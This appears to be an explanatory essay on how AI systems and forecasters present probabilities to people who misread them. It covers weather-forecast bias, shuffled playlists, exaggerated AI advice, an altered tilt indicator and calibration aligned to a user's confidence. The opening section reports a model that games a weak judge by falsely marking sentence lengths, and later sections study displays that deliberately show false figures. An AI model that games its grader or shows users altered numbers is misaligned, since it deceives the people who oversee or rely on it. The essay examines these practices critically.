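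Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why honesty might be rewarded more than lying even if the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a genuine attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so a model gets more reward on average by using the trick. If the model then denies the trick in its confession, it might fool the judge half the time. But it can easily show how the trick worked, and the judge can easily confirm it. If the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, the model gets more reward for honesty than for denial.

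They tried this with a deliberately weak judge on writing tasks that set the number of words in each sentence. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting such failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions rose towards 100%, even though the same judge graded them. The model exploited a systematic weakness in the judge, much as a policy can exploit a human misperception, but the judge was also a model and the experiment used no human labels.

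This supports the idea that a report can be easier to check than the work it describes. If the vault's AI admitted that there was a picture in front of the camera, someone could go and look. In the worst case Christiano and colleagues considered, people could not confirm the admission, so the AI would have less incentive to make it.

Confessions also concern the model's own conduct, so they can reveal only the failures it recognises. Barak and colleagues found that the model was more likely to miss a failure in its confession when it was confused than when it had deliberately broken an instruction. A model that has learned from mistaken labels that one of two equal circles is bigger would not recognise that answer as a failure. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the problems it is asked to look for and still omit those nobody thought to ask about.

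## Presenting answers to people who will misread them

A model's report can be accurate and honest and still leave the user with a false belief. Suppose the chance of rain is 5%, and most viewers of a forecast treat any chance that small as zero. The forecaster could state the same fact more clearly, for instance by saying that it rains on one in 20 days like this. The forecaster could also say 20%, either in the hope that viewers will discount it to about 5% or because viewers get angry when rain surprises them.

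The clearer wording is true, just as natural frequencies are a true way to explain a test result. The other two forecasts give the same false number, one to leave viewers with true beliefs and the other to please them. Viewers couldn't tell these two apart, but the forecasters would check for success differently. The first would ask viewers how likely they think rain is and compare their answers with how often it rains, while the second would count complaints.

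### The Weather Channel's low chances of rain

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 of the American channel's online forecasts with weather records from 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts gave an average chance of 23.2%, but it rained 18.0% of the time. Forecasts between 40% and 90% were about right.

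The statistician Nate Silver explained the bias in a 2012 article, excerpted in Curry (2012), *The weatherman is not a moron*. He wrote that people don't mind a fine day after a forecast of rain, but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told Silver that if its rain forecasts had "zero bias", "we'd probably be in trouble". ForecastWatch, which had supplied Silver with an analysis of rain forecasts, also describes the exaggeration in *Best Sellers* (2019) as a deliberate safeguard against irritated viewers.

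Bickel and Kim suggest that the channel's software was the cause. Forecasters didn't set the probabilities directly. They changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and the software changed the numbers as little as possible to fit it. The software counted anything up to 29% as dry, so it seems to have treated 5% and 20% as much the same. Rose, then a meteorologist and software designer at the channel, explained this procedure to them. Both accounts may be right, since a company has little reason to fix a fault that spares it complaints. But the 5.5% figure doesn't show whether the channel inflated its numbers on purpose. The evidence for that comes from later remarks.

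Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined almost 4.5 million of the channel's forecasts from November 2008 to October 2010 and found that the bias had also changed. Next-day forecasts were too high by an average of 0.6 percentage points in the warmer half of the year, down from 6.4 in the earlier data, and by 3.2 points in the colder half, up from 1.4. The later study left out same-day forecasts, so it doesn't show whether a "20%" forecast still meant a 5.5% chance of precipitation. The government's National Weather Service gave forecasts that were on average 1.7 to 6 points too low. That may be partly because it rarely displayed chances of 10% or less, and the researchers counted a blank as zero.

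The channel deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed that users would take this to mean the forecaster didn't know. But 50% is a strong forecast, because it rained only about 22% of the time. Marginal Revolution's *What's the chance of rain?* (2012) quotes Silver's book, which says that commercial forecasters flipped a coin and moved to 60% or 40%, making forecasts "both less accurate and less honest". In the channel's forecasts for eight days ahead, the most common figure was 60%. The channel may well have been right about how people read "50%", but a few more words would have prevented the misreading, such as "50%, more than twice the usual chance".

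Curry sees a precautionary logic in the high forecasts, since carrying an umbrella needlessly is much less unpleasant than getting soaked. That holds for umbrellas, but not for every precaution. Suppose a couple can hire a marquee for $200, and rain without one would cost them $2,000. Hiring it makes sense if the chance of rain is above 10%. A 20% forecast would lead them to hire it, but at the true 5.5% their expected loss from rain is only $110, so the forecast costs them $90 on average. The forecaster doesn't know what each viewer has at stake, but viewers can weigh that for themselves if they are given the true probability.

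A forecaster can also do harm by leaving out uncertainty to protect the public's trust. In April 1997, the National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold back 52 feet. The service's past errors implied about a 35% chance that the water would top the levees, but the forecasters left out the margin of error because they feared that the public would lose confidence in the forecast. The river reached 54 feet and damaged or destroyed more than three quarters of the city's homes. Silver points out that residents could have raised the flood walls with sandbags. The service now favours stating uncertainty as fully as possible.

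### Shuffled songs that sound random

According to a popular story, Spotify made its shuffle feature less random because real randomness sounded wrong to listeners. Spotify told this story itself in *How to shuffle songs?* (2014). The service had put playlists in a perfectly random order since its launch, and users complained that the order wasn't random because the same artist sometimes came up two or three times in quick succession. Random orders often do this. If a playlist has four songs by each of five artists and is put in random order, an average of three songs will directly follow another by the same artist.

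Spotify's new method spread each artist's songs through the playlist. Four songs by one band would appear about a quarter of the playlist apart, with gaps that varied between roughly 20% and 30% to make the order look more random. Spotify attributed the complaints to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails, and said it changed the method "so that the users are happier".

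That change did not last, according to Spotify's *Shuffle* (2025), which describes the feature as purely random for the five years up to November 2025. Paying subscribers now get a mode called Fewer Repeats by default. It generates several random orders, lowers the scores of those that put recently played songs early, and plays the order with the highest score. Choosing among random orders this way changes the odds, although Spotify maintains that it is "not changing the math behind randomness". In a ten-song playlist, a song you have just heard comes first in 10% of random orders. If the software draws two orders and keeps the one in which that song comes later, the song comes first only 1% of the time.

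This change does little harm, because a playlist isn't a claim about the world. Listeners' wish for variety is a matter of taste, and their only mistake was thinking that a random order would provide it. Spotify also explains both modes and still offers the purely random one. The 2014 method would be a bad way to assign patients to treatments in a medical trial, because doctors must not be able to guess which treatment comes next.

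### Advice that looks surer than it is

Exaggeration spared the Weather Channel complaints, but it can also improve people's answers. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), participants dated paintings, recognised American cities, spotted sarcasm or judged people's incomes. Each task had 32 questions, each with two possible answers. Participants marked their answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw an AI's advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker.

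The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched how often it was right. People changed their response only about half the time after seeing it. The researchers trained a small model to predict when people would change and by how much, and used it to choose how far to exaggerate the advice:

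log odds shown = α × log odds of the advice + β

Here the odds are for the answer that the advice favours. Neither α nor β can be negative, so the adjustment never changes which answer that is. If both were 1, the system would show a confidence of 60% as 80%, and would never show one below 73%.

The researchers then recruited another 50 Americans for each task and gave each person either the original or the exaggerated advice. The exaggerated advice made final answers more accurate on nearly all the tasks. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks in Britain, the exaggerated advice raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

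The main reason is probably that the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it. It was right 90% of the time for paintings, against 64% for people on their own, and 78% against 73% for sarcasm. When that is so, almost anything that makes people follow the advice more will raise their average accuracy. If the adviser were less accurate than the people, the same exaggeration would lower it. Exaggeration also makes wrong advice more persuasive, and participants never found out which of their answers were wrong.

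The experiment also doesn't show that people became better at judging how likely they were to be right. Vodrahalli and colleagues measured confidence, counting it as positive on right answers and negative on wrong ones, and the average rose. But that score goes up whenever people who are mostly right become surer of everything, including their mistakes. The researchers accept that their method can mislead users and say it is not ready for practical use.

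### A tilt indicator that exaggerates

Altering an instrument can be a more direct way to give its users true beliefs. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) built an assistant that predicts how a person will misread a display, then uses that prediction to find a display the person will read correctly. They tested it on 12 people in four tasks.

In one task, a video game, players fired thrusters to keep a spacecraft level as it landed. They tended to land at an unsafe angle, and the researchers suspected that they underestimated small tilts. The picture included a tilt indicator, which the assistant could turn, though it could not change the picture of the craft itself. The assistant learned from each person's play how they seemed to read the indicator, then set it to satisfy

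tilt the player infers from the indicator = true tilt of the craft

The assistant showed most players more tilt than there was, by an amount that varied from person to person. The craft stayed significantly more level, and players reported that they could tell more easily when it was tilting. Everyone played without help first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although it came abruptly when the assistant started.

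The assistant never observed what players believed. It assumed they acted almost perfectly on their beliefs, so it treated every late correction as a sign that they had misread the tilt. A player who reads the indicator correctly but reacts slowly would look the same. This is a practical case of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved cannot be solved from behaviour alone. Exaggeration might also help the slow player by prompting an earlier reaction, but it would do so by giving that player a false belief about the tilt.

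Two of the other tasks needed no false information. In one, people identified a handwritten digit as the assistant revealed its pixels one row at a time, choosing which row to show next. They were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 71.7% when the rows came in random order. In the other, people found their way across a simulated space from descriptions of nearby objects. The assistant learned which objects were missing from their mental map and mentioned only those that would help them work out where they were.

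The last task was a driving game in which the picture froze at regular intervals. Players steered as if the frozen picture were current, so it could mislead them even though it had once been accurate. When the assistant replaced it with a prediction of the current view of the road, the players as a group did much better. The predicted picture was artificial, but it was usually closer to the truth than the real, outdated one.

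### A reader who moves every number halfway to 50%

The limits of altering a number to suit its reader are easiest to see in a simple case. Suppose one user, on reading any probability, moves it halfway towards 50%:

belief = (number shown + 50%) ÷ 2

The system must show 90% to leave this user with a belief of 70%. A belief of 80% would require showing 110%, which is impossible. Showing 100% leaves the user at 75%, and showing 0% leaves them at 25%, so the system cannot make them nearly certain either way.

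Now suppose that a second user reads numbers literally, and both see the same screen. The true chance is 70%.

| Number shown | Halfway reader believes | Literal reader believes | Sum of squared errors (in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 70% | 100 |
| 74% | 62% | 74% | 80 |
| 90% | 70% | 90% | 400 |

Showing 90% corrects the halfway reader's belief but badly misleads the literal reader, who will expect one failure in ten and get three. The best compromise, by the measure in the last column, is 74%. That is hardly better than showing the true figure, and it leaves both readers with a wrong belief.

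A system that knew which user was reading could show each of them a different number, as the tilt indicator did, but this would take away the halfway reader's chance to improve. If the system always shows the true figure, this user can notice that events they thought 60% likely happen 70% of the time, and learn to stop discounting. If it shows 90% for those events instead, the user believes 70%, which matches how often they happen, so discounting seems to work. The user will then misread any unadjusted forecast from someone else.

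### The case for benevolent deception

Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, argue that designers should take helpful deception seriously. They say deception is already widespread in the design of computer systems, but its stigma has led researchers to focus on preventing malicious deception and ignore the beneficial kind. They call deception benevolent if it aims to benefit the user as well as the developer, and they want principles for designing it. They quote Gilbert Cockton's view that other disciplines "have delivered truth", while the goal of their own field "is to deliver value".

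The exaggerated tilt indicator is a good example for their side. The player wants to land safely, and an indicator that overstates the tilt may give them a better idea of the craft's position than one that shows the exact angle.

However, their definition concerns benefit, and a user can benefit without ending up with a true belief. The Weather Channel could have called its forecasts benevolent, since viewers stayed dry and the channel got fewer complaints. A developer that gains from a deception is also the least likely to notice when users stop benefiting. A stricter rule would allow an alteration only if someone has measured the beliefs it produces and found them more accurate. Neither the weather forecasts nor the exaggerated advice has passed such a test, and for the tilt indicator the researchers measured beliefs directly only in simulated users. OpenAI's 2025 honesty rules would, by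 default, have ruled out even the tilt indicator.

People also change in response to what they see. Vodrahalli and colleagues treated each participant's habits as fixed, but acknowledge that users may adapt to altered advice over time, for instance by discounting it. Reddy and colleagues report that adaptation tends to improve performance. That may be so in a game where players see within seconds how the craft responds, but someone who gets career advice may wait years to learn how good it was.

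*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) also raises the possibility that people's confidence in their own judgement drifts towards the confidence an AI displays. If so, an exaggerated confidence figure would change how far people trust the advice, and might also make them surer of themselves than they should be.

The halfway reader may also pass the exaggerated number on, by telling a colleague that the system gave a 90% chance or by pasting the figure into a spreadsheet. The colleague doesn't have the habit that the exaggeration was meant to correct, and the spreadsheet uses the number as entered. Suppose a project needs two independent steps to succeed, each with a true chance of 70%. The project's chance is 49%, but a spreadsheet with 90% for each step will calculate 81%.

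A user who discovers the exaggeration also has to wonder which other figures the system has altered. This may not matter much in a game. It matters more when a model answers questions about medicine, money and the news, because the user can't check most of its answers and has to rely on them as stated.

### Confidence that fits the user's own

People sometimes misuse an accurate confidence figure because of how it combines with what they already think. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that a perfectly calibrated AI can give confidence figures that no sensible user could use optimally. A sensible user here is one who never becomes less willing to act when the AI's confidence or their own goes up.

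Suppose, for example, that a doctor must decide whether to treat each of 300 patients, and an AI gives the chance that the treatment would help.

| Doctor's own confidence that it would help | AI's figure | Patients | Patients it would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 100 | 20 |
| High | 40% | 100 | 60 |
| Low | 60% | 50 | 40 |
| High | 60% | 50 | 20 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because the treatment would help 80 of the 200 patients given a 40% chance of benefit and 60 of the 100 given a 60% chance. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since the treatment would help 53% of the patients the doctor feels confident about and 40% of the others. The best policy is to treat every group in which more than half would benefit, which gives the right decision for 210 patients. But under this policy, a confident doctor has to treat when the AI's estimate is 40% and refuse when it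 is 60%. A doctor who responds sensibly to both figures can make the right decision for at most 200.

The AI's figures are accurate on average across all the doctor's patients, but not within the groups that the doctor can tell apart. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose human-aligned calibration. It requires that the figures still be calibrated, and that the true chance never fall when the AI's confidence and the user's both rise or stay the same. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the AI would show 20% or 80% when the doctor's confidence is low, and 60% or 40% when it is high. The doctor could then treat whenever the figure is above 50%, and would be right for 210 patients.

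This adjusts the display to the user without showing anything false. Each figure is the true frequency among patients about whom the doctor is equally confident, so the doctor can take it literally. The exaggerated advice also depended on a model of the user, but its figures were not true of any group. However, the system has to ask for the user's own judgement first, and it needs enough past cases at each level of confidence to calculate the figures. A colleague who receives the number also needs to know whose confidence was used to calculate it.

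Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the effect in existing data from 471 Americans who did the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. People raised their confidence when the AI's was higher, whatever they had thought before, as the theory assumes. Advice improved their judgements on every task, but they did better than the AI alone only on the cities task, where the AI's confidence fitted theirs best. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive, as the researchers say.

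Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later ran an experiment with 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The player then saw an AI's calibrated estimate and could change the guess. The researchers controlled alignment by skewing which cards players saw. In the worst-aligned group, for any given AI estimate, players tended to see more red cards when the pile held fewer.

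When their first guess was not the better bet, players in the two well-aligned groups switched to the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the worst-aligned group. But the AI gave all three groups the same kind of estimate, and only the cards differed. Developers usually can't change what evidence people have, so the more practical test was to give another group misleading cards and recalibrate the AI's estimates to fit the players' confidence. This gained about 2 points, though the evidence for the gain was strong only when the first guess had been right, and weak when it had been wrong. Recalibration removed only part of the misalignment, so a better version might do more.

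Alignment might also make it easier to learn when to trust an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses someone who makes many decisions with an AI's help and finds out the right answer after each. Without alignment, this person may have to learn separately what to do for every combination of their own confidence and the AI's, which makes 300 combinations if they have three levels of confidence and the AI has 100. With perfect alignment, they need to learn only three cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence, and should act whenever the AI's confidence is above the relevant one.

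The theory expresses this as regret, the total value lost over T decisions compared with always following the best policy. If H is the number of levels of the person's confidence and B the number of AI figures, then

without alignment, in the worst case: regret grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T)

with perfect alignment: regret grows no faster than √(H × T × log T)

so the number of AI figures no longer matters. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this with a learning program on data from two earlier studies, including the card game. The program could still benefit from assuming perfect alignment when the alignment was imperfect, provided that a weaker form of it held. People may learn less efficiently than the program, and many never find out whether a piece of advice was right.

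### Showing the appearance and the measurement together

Many American cars have a side mirror that makes the traffic behind look farther away than it is. Reddy and colleagues mention the warning engraved on it, "objects in mirror may be closer than they appear", which lets the driver see the correction in the same place as the distorted image. The correction is crude because it doesn't specify how much closer the objects are, but it isn't misleading, and it works for a driver who has never used such a mirror.

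A screen can also show the size of the error. For the Ebbinghaus drawing, a model could draw two parallel lines touching the top and bottom of both middle circles. The user could then see that both circles fit the same gap, even though the surrounding circles still made them look unequal. OpenAI's white lines did something similar for the people who judged the robot hand.

For the halfway reader, the system could show "70%" and add that, of 100 past forecasts like this one, 70 came true. If the system knows about the reader's habit, it can also say, "You have tended to treat our forecasts as less certain than they turn out to be." These additions don't mislead the literal reader, and a colleague who receives the figure gets the right one. This approach also works when the true chance is 80%, which no altered number could convey to the halfway reader. A weather service could likewise keep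 its forecast separate from its advice: "5% chance of rain. Take an umbrella if getting wet would spoil your day."

When people have no time to read extra words, such as a player with ten seconds to land a spacecraft, the display could keep the exaggeration and label it. An indicator marked "tilt × 2" is no more deceptive than a magnifying glass, and the exact angle could appear beside it as a number. The landing game came close to this, because it always showed the craft itself at its true angle next to the exaggerated indicator.

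Labeling the exaggeration could weaken its effect, depending on how it works. If it helps by making small tilts easier to see, players should land just as well when they know about it. But if it helps by giving them a false belief about the scale, they may correct for the exaggeration and lose the benefit. Similarly, someone who knows that exaggerated advice of "80%" stands for 60% may go back to ignoring it. Experimenters could test this by rerunning both studies and telling half of the participants about the exaggeration.
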